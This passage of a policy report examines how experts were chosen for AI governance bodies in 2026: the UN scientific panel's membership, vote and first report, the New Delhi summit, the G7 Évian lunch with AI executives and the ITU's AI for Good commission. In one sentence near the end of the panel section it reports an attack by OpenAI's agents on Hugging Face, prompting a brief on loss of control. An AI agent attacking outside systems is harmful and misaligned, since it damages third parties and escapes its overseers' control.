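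The limits reduced America's share of the seats but did not remove its advantage. Ten of the 40 members belong to American universities or work for American-owned companies, a much smaller share than the American share of the academic and civil society entries at Bletchley. The number rises to 13 if it includes Ressa's post at Columbia, Tuka Alhanai's at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi, and Mateen's at PATH, a health non-profit based in Seattle. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most allowed for one affiliation.

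### Company employees, state posts and specialists in catastrophic risk

The next table is based on the posts and subjects in the members' profiles. A job at a public university does not count as a state post. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Group | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Company posts | 7: Barral, Dramé, Neznamov, Nickel, Orús, Savarese, Tadesse | 3: Alhanai, Marivate, Sankowski |
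| State posts | 2: Lu, Matsuo | 3: Neznamov, Teo, Wang |
| Specialists in catastrophic risk | 1: Bengio | 2: Lu, Nickel |

When Oweke wrote about large American technology firms, he had in mind four of the seven company members: Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. They count as Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, not American, so a limit by nationality could not have kept their employers out. A limit of two members per affiliation did not affect them either, because they work for four different companies. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

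The other three are Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, a Russian bank; Román Orús, a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing; and Dramé, who runs CoastGIS. Savarese and Orús are also professors. The three doubtful cases are academics who helped found companies but seem to do most of their work elsewhere.

Few members work directly for a government. Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. It is less clear whether to count Neznamov, who works for a state-owned bank, Leslie Teo, who works for the national programme AI Singapore, and Jian Wang, who works for a state-backed laboratory in Zhejiang. The open call evidently produced a very different membership from that of the safety report's Expert Advisory Panel, where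 officials held about two-thirds of the filled seats.

Bengio is the panel's only clear specialist in catastrophic risk. Nickel leads alignment research at Meta, and Lu contributes to AI safety work, but neither profile mentions catastrophe. At least seven groups on Bletchley's guest list had catastrophic risk as their main concern. The panel's membership would be an odd choice if the UN wanted it to concentrate on the dangers of advanced AI.

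### Which members governments nominated

Only one nomination is on the public record, and it became public because another government objected. When the Assembly voted, Ukraine's representative expressed reservations about the expert "nominated by the Russian Federation". The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* identified him as Neznamov. He chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics and leads Sberbank's work on what it calls human-centric AI, which makes him an obvious candidate for a government that wanted someone who would reliably represent its views.

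Several others look like people their governments would have put forward. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs Zhejiang Lab. The second Chinese member, Haitao Song, is a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose profile stresses his work with policymakers. Matsuo already advises the Japanese cabinet. India had already named Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as its adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

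But all four might have won a seat without any help. Ravindran has worked on AI for more than three decades and founded a centre for responsible AI. Wang built one of the largest cloud businesses in the world. A government could easily nominate a reviewer's first choice, and no one can separate the two explanations unless the UN publishes the nominations.

Some governments publicly welcomed their nationals' appointment to the panel. The UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of a discussion on 19 June, records Poland and the United Arab Emirates as proud to have a citizen among the members. Brazil's representative said that Teresa Ludermir, a professor at the Federal University of Pernambuco, embodied the approach to AI that Brazil had consistently advocated. This statement came four months after her appointment and doesn't show that Brazil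 nominated her.

The American members do not fit this pattern. Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota works on data mining and scientific computing, and Martha Palmer is a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Both have distinguished records, but neither is a national champion in the way that Wang is. The United States, which disliked the project, may not have nominated anyone.

Ressa's case is the best argument for letting people apply without their government's approval. She told the Assembly in June that her government was "no longer trying to jail me", a reference to the prosecutions she had faced as a journalist. By then the Philippine delegation was thanking her warmly. If only governments could propose members, someone in her position a few years earlier would have had very little chance of joining the panel.

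### The vote of 12 February

At the start of its meeting on 12 February, the Assembly appointed two inspectors, one of them American, to a UN oversight body without a vote. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on the AI panel. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The remaining 72 members of the Assembly did not vote. Many of them were developing countries, which had fought for the Assembly's right to approve the panel's members. At least 16 of the Group of 77's 133 voting members did not vote for the list. The real number was probably much higher, because America's allies in Europe and Asia also supported the list, as did China and Russia.

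The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. According to the Associated Press, she also said that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

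The complaint about regulation is weak because the panel cannot make rules or even recommend policies. The worry about authoritarian influence has more substance in the case of Neznamov, whose government nominated him. That worry would be hard to extend to everyone from a country Washington distrusts. Heidari, for instance, is Iranian but works for an American university.

The United States had a point about transparency, as the first table in this section suggests. The UN named the bodies that carried out the review but did not explain how they reached their decisions. Still, a more open process probably would not have won the American vote, because Lovelace also said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

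Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Neznamov. According to the UN summary of the debate, its representative said that he had close links with several Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The wording overstates his job, because he manages one area of work at Sberbank, not the whole bank. But the concern is reasonable, because an employee of a state-owned company who was also nominated by his government has two reasons to avoid embarrassing it, despite the rule that members serve in a personal capacity.

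The Assembly voted on all 40 people together, so Ukraine, which abstained, could not reject Neznamov alone.

Most replies addressed the vote rather than the objections. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted that anyone had called for a vote. Mexico came closest to answering the American complaint about the selection, praising the "reflection and diligence" behind it and the balance of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development. China spoke about the panel's future work and wanted help for developing countries to be a core issue.

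Britain's representative voted for the list and then urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. This came close to admitting that nobody had settled these matters beforehand.

### The election of the co-chairs

The members met for the first time on 3 March and elected Bengio and Ressa to the panel's leadership, which consists of two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The election mattered more than such elections usually do because, as Oweke pointed out, the leadership has to work out the panel's rules of procedure.

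Fame is probably the main explanation. Ressa said in June that the members had not really known each other and had never worked together. People in that position tend to choose names they recognise, and the list contained one Nobel Peace Prize winner and one Turing Award winner with experience chairing an international report. The two also balance each other, since one is a computer scientist from a rich country and the other is a journalist from a developing country who knows the harm AI and social media can do to politics.

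A shared view of risk explains less about the choice of co-chairs. Hardly any of the colleagues who elected Bengio specialise in catastrophic risk. Ressa had some connection to the subject, since Agence France-Presse had reported that she was expected at the conference on safe and ethical AI held during the week of the Paris summit. But when the co-chairs answered questions from governments in June, they stressed different dangers. Bengio said the world's blind spot was its failure to prepare for the different ways AI might develop. Ressa, speaking for herself, said that a society that lost the battle for facts would lose every other battle.

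For Bengio the election was a new kind of appointment, because this time other experts chose him and not a government.

### How the panel wrote its first report

The panel had four months to write a text for a UN conference in Geneva in July. Bengio described the method to the Assembly on 19 June. The members set up seven working groups and ranked the ones they wanted to join. They could also read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. They met in person in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host them. They also formed a smaller team there, with at least one volunteer from each group, to make urgent editorial decisions.

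Every member could read the whole final text and decide whether to sign, and nobody refused. A member who did could have had the disagreement printed at the end of the report, but no single member could block the report. Bengio therefore has much less formal power here than over the International AI Safety Report.

At the June meeting, the Group of 77 and the Philippines asked for recommendations that developing countries could use. India asked the panel to pay as much attention to AI's benefits as to its risks. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

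The European Union asked the most direct question about independence, which concerned conflicts of interest. Its representative pointed out that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and wanted safeguards to keep those institutions out of the panel's internal discussions.

Ressa answered that interest in the panel's work was healthy and different from interference. She listed four safeguards: continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. She said members also raised any concerns about undue influence with one another. These measures are sensible, but nearly all of them work inside the panel, so outsiders have to trust that they are enough.

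### The dispute over the first report

The preliminary report came out on 1 July. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not earned trust in the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. But it did not give the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was in kind.

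The critics said explicitly that this was not evidence of capture. They were not hostile to the idea of a panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed it. All three funding governments have nationals among the members, but so do 34 other countries, so the overlap is weak evidence of capture.

Their case on disclosure is strong. The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and Ressa confirmed that they do so continually, but the public cannot see these disclosures. The members' page shows that Barral works for Google DeepMind, but it is much harder to find out whether a professor owns shares in an AI company or receives fees or research money from one.

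Other scientific bodies differ on whether to disclose their experts' interests, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledge. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The AI panel's secrecy is therefore not unusual, but the panel seems to lack a separate committee to check the declarations and tell a member to step aside when necessary, which was one of the critics' proposals.

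The UN had stated on its website that it neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings, but critics complained that it was unclear whether governments could filter them. Their related worry about the secretariat is harder to dismiss. They wanted a clear barrier between the panel's scientific work and the UN technology office, which has its own policies to promote.

The critics have the stronger argument about how the panel handled disagreement. Ressa had told governments that dissent within the panel "stays visible", but also warned that a text that 40 people must accept moves towards the centre. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Readers of the report learn that no member endorsed every point, but not what the members disagreed about. Britain had asked in February for a public account of how the panel would handle such differences, and asked again in June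 whether the panel would publish its methods.

The more serious objection, from Tucker and colleagues, was that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave much thinner treatment to the harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They didn't doubt those members' integrity, but the panel hadn't explained how it ranked its topics, so nobody could tell whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from who was on the panel.

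The contents only partly support this. The summary on the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists seven areas, and at least four of them deal largely with how people already use AI: its applications in fields such as health and farming, its economic effects, human rights and democracy, and culture and child safety. However, the central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, which is close to what Bengio has argued since 2023. In the UN press release for the launch, he said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

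The panel has only one clear specialist, so the number of specialists cannot explain this emphasis. If Bengio did have an unusual influence, it most likely came through source material and staff. Ressa told the Assembly that Bengio's International AI Safety Report had been an important source and that the panel had relied on its synthesis of AI's capabilities and risks. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, reported that several members of its community had contributed to the panel's report. Britain had asked in June how members and non-members divided the drafting, and Ressa's remark about limited roles for support staff answered only part of the question.

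All this has a possible innocent explanation. The safety report was the largest summary of research on the subject, and a panel with four months to write would have been foolish to ignore it. Each of the 40 members could also have refused to sign a text that reflected one man's worries. People with no particular interest in catastrophic risks may well have looked at the evidence and found it alarming.

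Tucker and colleagues also said that the report relied heavily on evidence from AI developers, or people close to them, for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Excluding company employees from the panel would not have changed the source of that evidence.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a related fault in the report's definition of AI. He argued that it obscured the role of the people who design and develop the systems more than earlier definitions from the OECD and the European Union did. He thought this was inconsistent with a sensible passage later in the report that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. If he is right, companies have at least as much to gain from the wording as people who fear that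 AI will escape human control.

The subjects the panel later chose have not settled the matter. In June, Ressa said the members had discussed briefs on the environment, child safety and whether existing ways of governing AI work. On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first brief, which was about loss of control. But the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer would have given almost any panel reason to put that subject first.

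## New Delhi and Évian, 2026: company executives in the leading places

India opened the fourth AI summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, four days after the General Assembly appointed the UN scientific panel. The UN had mostly picked researchers. India also held a symposium for researchers, but it gave company executives most of the prominent places that did not go to politicians. France did much the same at the G7 summit in June, as did a UN agency when it launched a commission in July.

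### How India filled the week

India planned for more than 150,000 visitors, 22 heads of state or government, 45 ministers, over 100 chief executives and more than 300 side events, according to StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet For Largest Global Meet On AI* (2026). The event drew over 500,000 visits, presumably including repeat visits by the same people, according to *Scaling the summit* (2026) in Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras.

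The organisers divided the subject matter among seven working groups. One covered "Safe and Trusted AI", much as trust in AI had been one of five tracks in Paris. The others covered science, skills, inclusion, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth. An exhibition ran all week. The researchers' main event, a symposium, took place on 18 February. The leaders' plenary and the executives' main event, a roundtable with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, both took place the next day.

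It is unclear who chose the speakers for most of the programme. Indian officials evidently dealt with the most famous guests individually. A week before the summit, they said Sam Altman of OpenAI was "most likely" to attend and were still talking to executives from Meta and Microsoft. They also said more than 500 leading figures in AI had confirmed. But the government does not seem to have published selection criteria for the symposium or the panels, and the organisers of the 300 side events probably picked many of their own speakers.

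The best guide to whom India wanted people to notice is a list of featured guests in Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published six days before the opening. It has eleven global names, whom the newspaper expected to headline the main sessions:

- seven chief executives: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare and Arthur Mensch of Mistral
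- two other senior executives, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Brad Smith of Microsoft
- Bill Gates, as chair of his foundation
- Yann LeCun

LeCun was the only one of the eleven with a university post, and by then he was also executive chairman of a company, AMI Labs. Bengio was not on the list, but the newspaper may have picked its names from a longer one, so his absence proves little.

The seven Indians on the list also all came from companies. At least three worked for American-owned companies: Manish Gupta of Google DeepMind, Ravi Kumar S of Cognizant and Arundhati Bhattacharya of Salesforce India. Gupta was probably the closest to a research scientist. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, India's adviser to the International AI Safety Report, was not on the list, though he may well have spoken at another point that week.

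India promoted its companies more visibly than its scientists. Modi posed with smart glasses made by Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that also showed two language models at the exhibition. The Reliance and Adani groups pledged a combined $210 billion for AI development in India. IIT Bombay, a public university, also showed a model that works in 22 Indian languages. But according to the magazine Shaastra, one private university, Galgotias, had a larger stand than four IITs and a research institute in the same hall combined. (The organisers told Galgotias to leave after one of its staff presented a Chinese robot dog as the university's own work.) Shaastra is published by an IIT, so it is not a neutral judge, and the size of a stand may only reflect what the exhibitor was willing to pay. Still, as in Paris, there is much better evidence that the host promoted companies as national champions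 than that it promoted scientists.

### The main stage and the side rooms

Modi, Macron and Guterres all spoke on 19 February, and safety came up in their speeches. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, reported that Modi asked for responsible ways of governing AI and that Macron wanted to protect children from digital abuse. But she described the summit as a whole as an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair" in which safety was just one aspect. Modi also called the leading AI executives on stage to join hands for a photograph. Altman and Amodei, who stood next to each other, raised their fists instead.

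Two featured guests did not appear. Huang cancelled days before his speech, and an Nvidia colleague later said he was ill. Gates withdrew a few hours before his keynote, amid renewed scrutiny of his past contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His foundation said he wanted to keep the focus on the summit's priorities. Neither man had been invited as an AI scientist, so their absence hardly changed the balance of expert opinion.

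Bengio came to New Delhi but could not attend the event on his safety report in person. It took place at the Canadian embassy, and he was stuck at a roadblock for 45 minutes because police had closed roads to let important visitors through. He spoke to the guests over a blurry video link and then went to a dinner with Modi, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*.

This is weak evidence that India wanted to keep Bengio at the edge of the summit. He is Canadian, so his embassy was a natural place to discuss the report. Indian officials had listed the report among the summit's expected results, and an Indian minister had written a foreword for it. The traffic delayed everyone, and Sara Hooker, who runs the AI company Adaptation Labs, spent four hours in it and missed the prime minister's dinner. A seat at that dinner may have been worth more to Bengio than a speech in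 the exhibition halls.

Even so, a very large programme can weaken a view's influence without excluding anyone who holds it. Bletchley had only eight discussions on the first day, so a minister had a fair chance of hearing people argue over loss of control. New Delhi had hundreds of events spread across a gridlocked city, and most ministers would have heard Bengio's case only if they went looking for it. A host with little space influences the discussion mainly through the guest list, but when there is room for almost everyone, the main stage and the timetable matter more.

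This kind of dilution affects all views, including LeCun's. Nolan reports that several speakers learned the time and place of their sessions too late, and that several panels seem to have gone ahead with someone missing. An enthusiast for AI in farming could lose an audience this way as easily as a safety researcher. But the optimistic case was also made on the main stage, in the exhibition and through the investment announcements. India could have produced this result unintentionally, just by trying to hold the biggest summit so far.

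### The guest list and the declaration

The summit's declaration reflected Bengio's concerns less than the guest list did. In an analysis for CEPA, Anda Bologa found that the declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety", which the Bletchley conclusions repeat. The declaration says that possible security aspects remain important, but addresses them through voluntary measures, technical tools and shared guidance. Bologa reads its main promise as growth and the spread of AI.

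Counting words is a crude test, because a text can address a danger under another name. Besides the declaration, the summit also produced voluntary commitments for companies that develop frontier AI. But the difference from Bletchley is too large to be an accident of drafting.

At least three of the eleven featured guests, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and only LeCun was well known for dismissing that risk. Those three would have been odd choices if India had been looking for experts who shared its emphasis on growth. India more likely invited them because their companies had the models, money and computing power it wanted.

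Diplomats also have their own reasons for leaving things out. Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations backing the declaration at the end of the summit, and Bologa later counted 91 countries. They included the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, and China, which sent no delegation because the summit fell during its New Year holiday. Bologa argues that the text attracted so many governments because it committed them to so little. An expert on the main stage would have had trouble changing that.

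### Évian: twelve companies at lunch with the G7

On 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit in Évian, AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch on the safe and rapid adoption of AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists six of the companies France invited: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral. Several smaller developers also came. The table combines the names in *The G7's Flexible Reset* (Mahli, 2026) with those in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026).

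| Country | Companies at the lunch | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Alexandr Wang, Marc Benioff |
| Canada | Cohere | Aidan Gomez |
| France | Mistral | Arthur Mensch |
| Germany | Black Forest Labs | Robin Rombach |
| Italy | Domyn | Its chief executive |
| Japan | Sakana AI | Ren Ito |
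| United Kingdom | Synthesia | Victor Riparbelli |
| India (guest country) | Sarvam AI | Pratyush Kumar |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, each of the other six G7 countries had exactly one company at the lunch. Technical standing alone would probably not have produced such an even spread, so someone wanted every leader to have a company from home there. The lunch is a clear case of governments treating AI companies as national representatives. Mistral was the only French company, so the host did not favour its own industry in numbers.

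France issued the invitations. President Macron's office released the guest list, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026), and Macron invited Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Altman, Amodei, and Hassabis are heading to the G7*. It is less clear whether Macron's staff also picked the smaller companies or asked each government to suggest one.

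The executives sat at the same table as the national leaders. Axios' *New global order* (2026) describes a photograph of Donald Trump between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Benioff. Mahli calls the executives "quasi-diplomatic players" and contrasts this role with that of a technical adviser, who answers questions and leaves the bargaining to governments.

Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, found only one earlier formal session between leaders and company heads at such a summit, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. France also hosted that summit, under Nicolas Sarkozy. Tanner and colleagues see Évian as continuing the approach Macron took in Paris in 2025, when he put market leaders beside politicians.

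No independent scientist seems to have had a comparable seat. The G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto lists the heads of the African Development Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD among the participants, but nobody from a university or a scientific body. The OECD does its own research on AI, so its secretary-general was probably the closest to an independent source of expertise. Hassabis is a Nobel laureate, but he came as the head of Google DeepMind. The published guest lists were incomplete, so a scientist could have attended unnoticed, though not in as prominent a place as Altman's.

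The omission looks odd given that Altman told the leaders the world needed an international forum that "provides expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" (Newsday, 2026). Bengio's safety report already provided some of this analysis, and the UN scientific panel was two weeks from publishing its own report.

The executives' proposals went well beyond science. Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition on AI. Amodei said cooperation should include controlled access to frontier models and trade in chips and components that excluded China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, an account that comes from people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that governments and companies had discussed a forum of democratic countries,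 also led by the United States, to set AI safety standards. Gomez of Cohere said only that the consensus was "we need something". The lunch created no new institution.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, gave executives a more permanent role on 2 July, when it launched the AI for Good Global Commission. The co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Benioff of Salesforce, and the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is the permanent vice-chair. Commissioners meet once a year and issue short calls to action. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists the 44 founding members, and the table sorts them by their main post.

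| Kind of member | Number |
|---|---|
| Company executives and investors | 27 |
| Officials of international organisations | 6 |
| Ministers | 5 |
| Heads of state | 3 |
| Non-profit organisations | 2 |
| Industry associations | 1 |
| Universities and research institutes | 0 |

The commission has more than three executives for each politician. Among its members, Benioff, Gomez and Ito were also at Évian, Anthropic's Jack Clark at the Security Council and Singapore's Josephine Teo at Bletchley. Nobody has a seat as an independent scientist, though James Manyika oversees research at Google.

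The ITU convened the commission and provides its secretariat, so it presumably chose the members, perhaps with help from the co-chairs. The AI for Good Global Commission's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* contains no rule for choosing them. It describes the commission as building on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO have run for more than 15 years to promote internet access. That history helps explain why the members include the heads of four groups with large telephone businesses (Bharti, MTN, Orange and Vodafone) and of the GSMA, which represents mobile operators. The ITU would have known these people already, and they are useful for its aim of reaching the 2.2 billion people still offline.

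In the week of the commission's first meeting, more than 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, and 11 individuals complained to Bogdan-Martin about the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they pointed out that the ITU had spent two decades defending the principle that governments and companies should not run the internet alone. They asked for independent seats on the commission, not just consultation, and for an explanation of how the commission's work related to that of the UN scientific panel.

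Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when a technology harms them, so a commission without such groups is likely to learn of failures late. The complaint about academics is accurate, but her statement that the commission had excluded civil society is only almost right, because two members come from non-profits: Eric Salobir, a priest who runs the Human Technology Foundation, and Jesper Brodin, who chairs the B Team and advises the IKEA Foundation.

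The ITU may have taken some notice of the letter. An early version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page said that the commission brought together leaders from government, business, civil society and international institutions. By August the commission had removed "civil society" from that sentence, which made it more accurate, and added that new commissioners would join to widen the range of expertise. The addition could be a response to the letter or something the ITU had already planned.

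### What governments and everyone else asked for in Geneva

The commission first met on 8 July, the day after the UN finished its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same city. Governments had created the dialogue and the scientific panel in the same resolution. The two-day dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Bengio and Ressa presented the panel's report to a large hall in a plenary session. This was the closest independent scientists came that summer to the position executives had at Évian, where the executives had lunch with national leaders.

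Before the dialogue, the UN asked governments and other organisations what it should concentrate on, and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, computing power and institutions they need. Most of the other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

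The form of the question makes the gap hard to measure. The question listed themes from the resolution and asked respondents to select no more than four, as the OECD's reply (2026) shows. A respondent could therefore choose both safety and capacity-building without saying which mattered more, as CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, did. It also ticked the social and economic implications of AI and the compatibility of different countries' rules, but left out human rights, transparency and open-source software. If the UN produced its rankings by counting ticks, a group could have put safety first by a small margin. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is also broad enough to cover both a faulty medical device and a machine beyond human control.

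Even with those cautions, the result is informative about how experts were chosen. Governments themselves ranked capacity-building first, and they choose the guests, so the declining attention to safety at the summits can't simply be blamed on the executives who attended. A host that mainly wants data centres, training and investment has good reason to invite the people who can provide them. Many of the governments that answered were presumably from developing countries, for which the lack of computing power is a more immediate problem than the behaviour of the most advanced models. An organisation's answers to the UN may differ from what it lobbies for at home.

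### The case for and against inviting executives

Kirton observes that no G7 leader is an expert on AI and says that Anthropic's Mythos model, which exposed weaknesses in their countries' cybersecurity, shocked them all. Executives such as Amodei can tell leaders what their companies are still developing. Independent scientists can test a model after its release but usually have little access to it before then.

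Executives can also carry out what they agree to, as the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments could. If a group of professors agrees that developers should test their models before release, a company or a government still has to act. Mahli compares the leading AI companies to states because they control important infrastructure and technology with military uses. On that view, leaving them out of the discussion would be like negotiating over oil without the producers. Benioff made a milder version of the argument for the new commission, telling Axios that it would join those who build and deploy AI with those who shape policy (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026).

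The main objection is that executives have a great deal to gain or lose from the leaders' decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock market listings in the two and a half weeks before Évian. Days before the summit, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, so Amodei was a party to one of the disputes the leaders were discussing. Gomez said openly that Cohere wanted to use the meeting to extend its partnerships to all the G7 countries. The executives' advice may still have been sound, but a leader with no expert of her own at the table would have had difficulty telling it from salesmanship.

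A second objection concerns legitimacy. Behram notes in *The Company They Keep* (2026) that the G7 had until recently treated these firms as companies to regulate and was now courting them as guests. Voters did not choose the executives and cannot remove them. Altman seemed to concede the point at the lunch when he said that the future of AI should not be shaped only by the companies that build the most capable systems.

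The case for executives justifies inviting some of them, but not only them. An independent scientist at the Évian lunch could have questioned the executives' claims in front of the leaders. France showed that a meeting can include both when it put Bengio before Altman and Amodei at the Security Council three months later. The argument that executives are well informed is also much weaker for the ITU's commission than for Évian, because most of the commission's business members do not build advanced AI. Its founding members include the heads of Pfizer, the steel company ArcelorMittal and the cheese maker Bel. They can help spread the technology, but they are not obviously better informed about its risks than a computer science professor.

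### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028, according to CEPA. The Swiss government does not appear to have said how it will choose speakers or scientists. At a workshop described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, officials from its communications office said they wanted people and companies from developing countries to have a proper part in the summit. They hoped to learn from other digital negotiations how to include groups other than governments and industry. They also planned to involve organisations based in Geneva, including the Red Cross, the International Labour Organisation and the ITU.

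These plans would address some of the complaints about earlier guest lists. The International Labour Organisation, for example, gives trade unions a part in its decisions, and their absence from summits had been a complaint since Bletchley. But the officials were speaking to a workshop that included civil society groups, who would have wanted to hear this, and wide participation in a summit does not guarantee anyone a place on its main stage.

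The UN dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when it will consider the scientific panel's next annual report. Governments have not yet authorised any later sessions, although the panel's term runs beyond that date.
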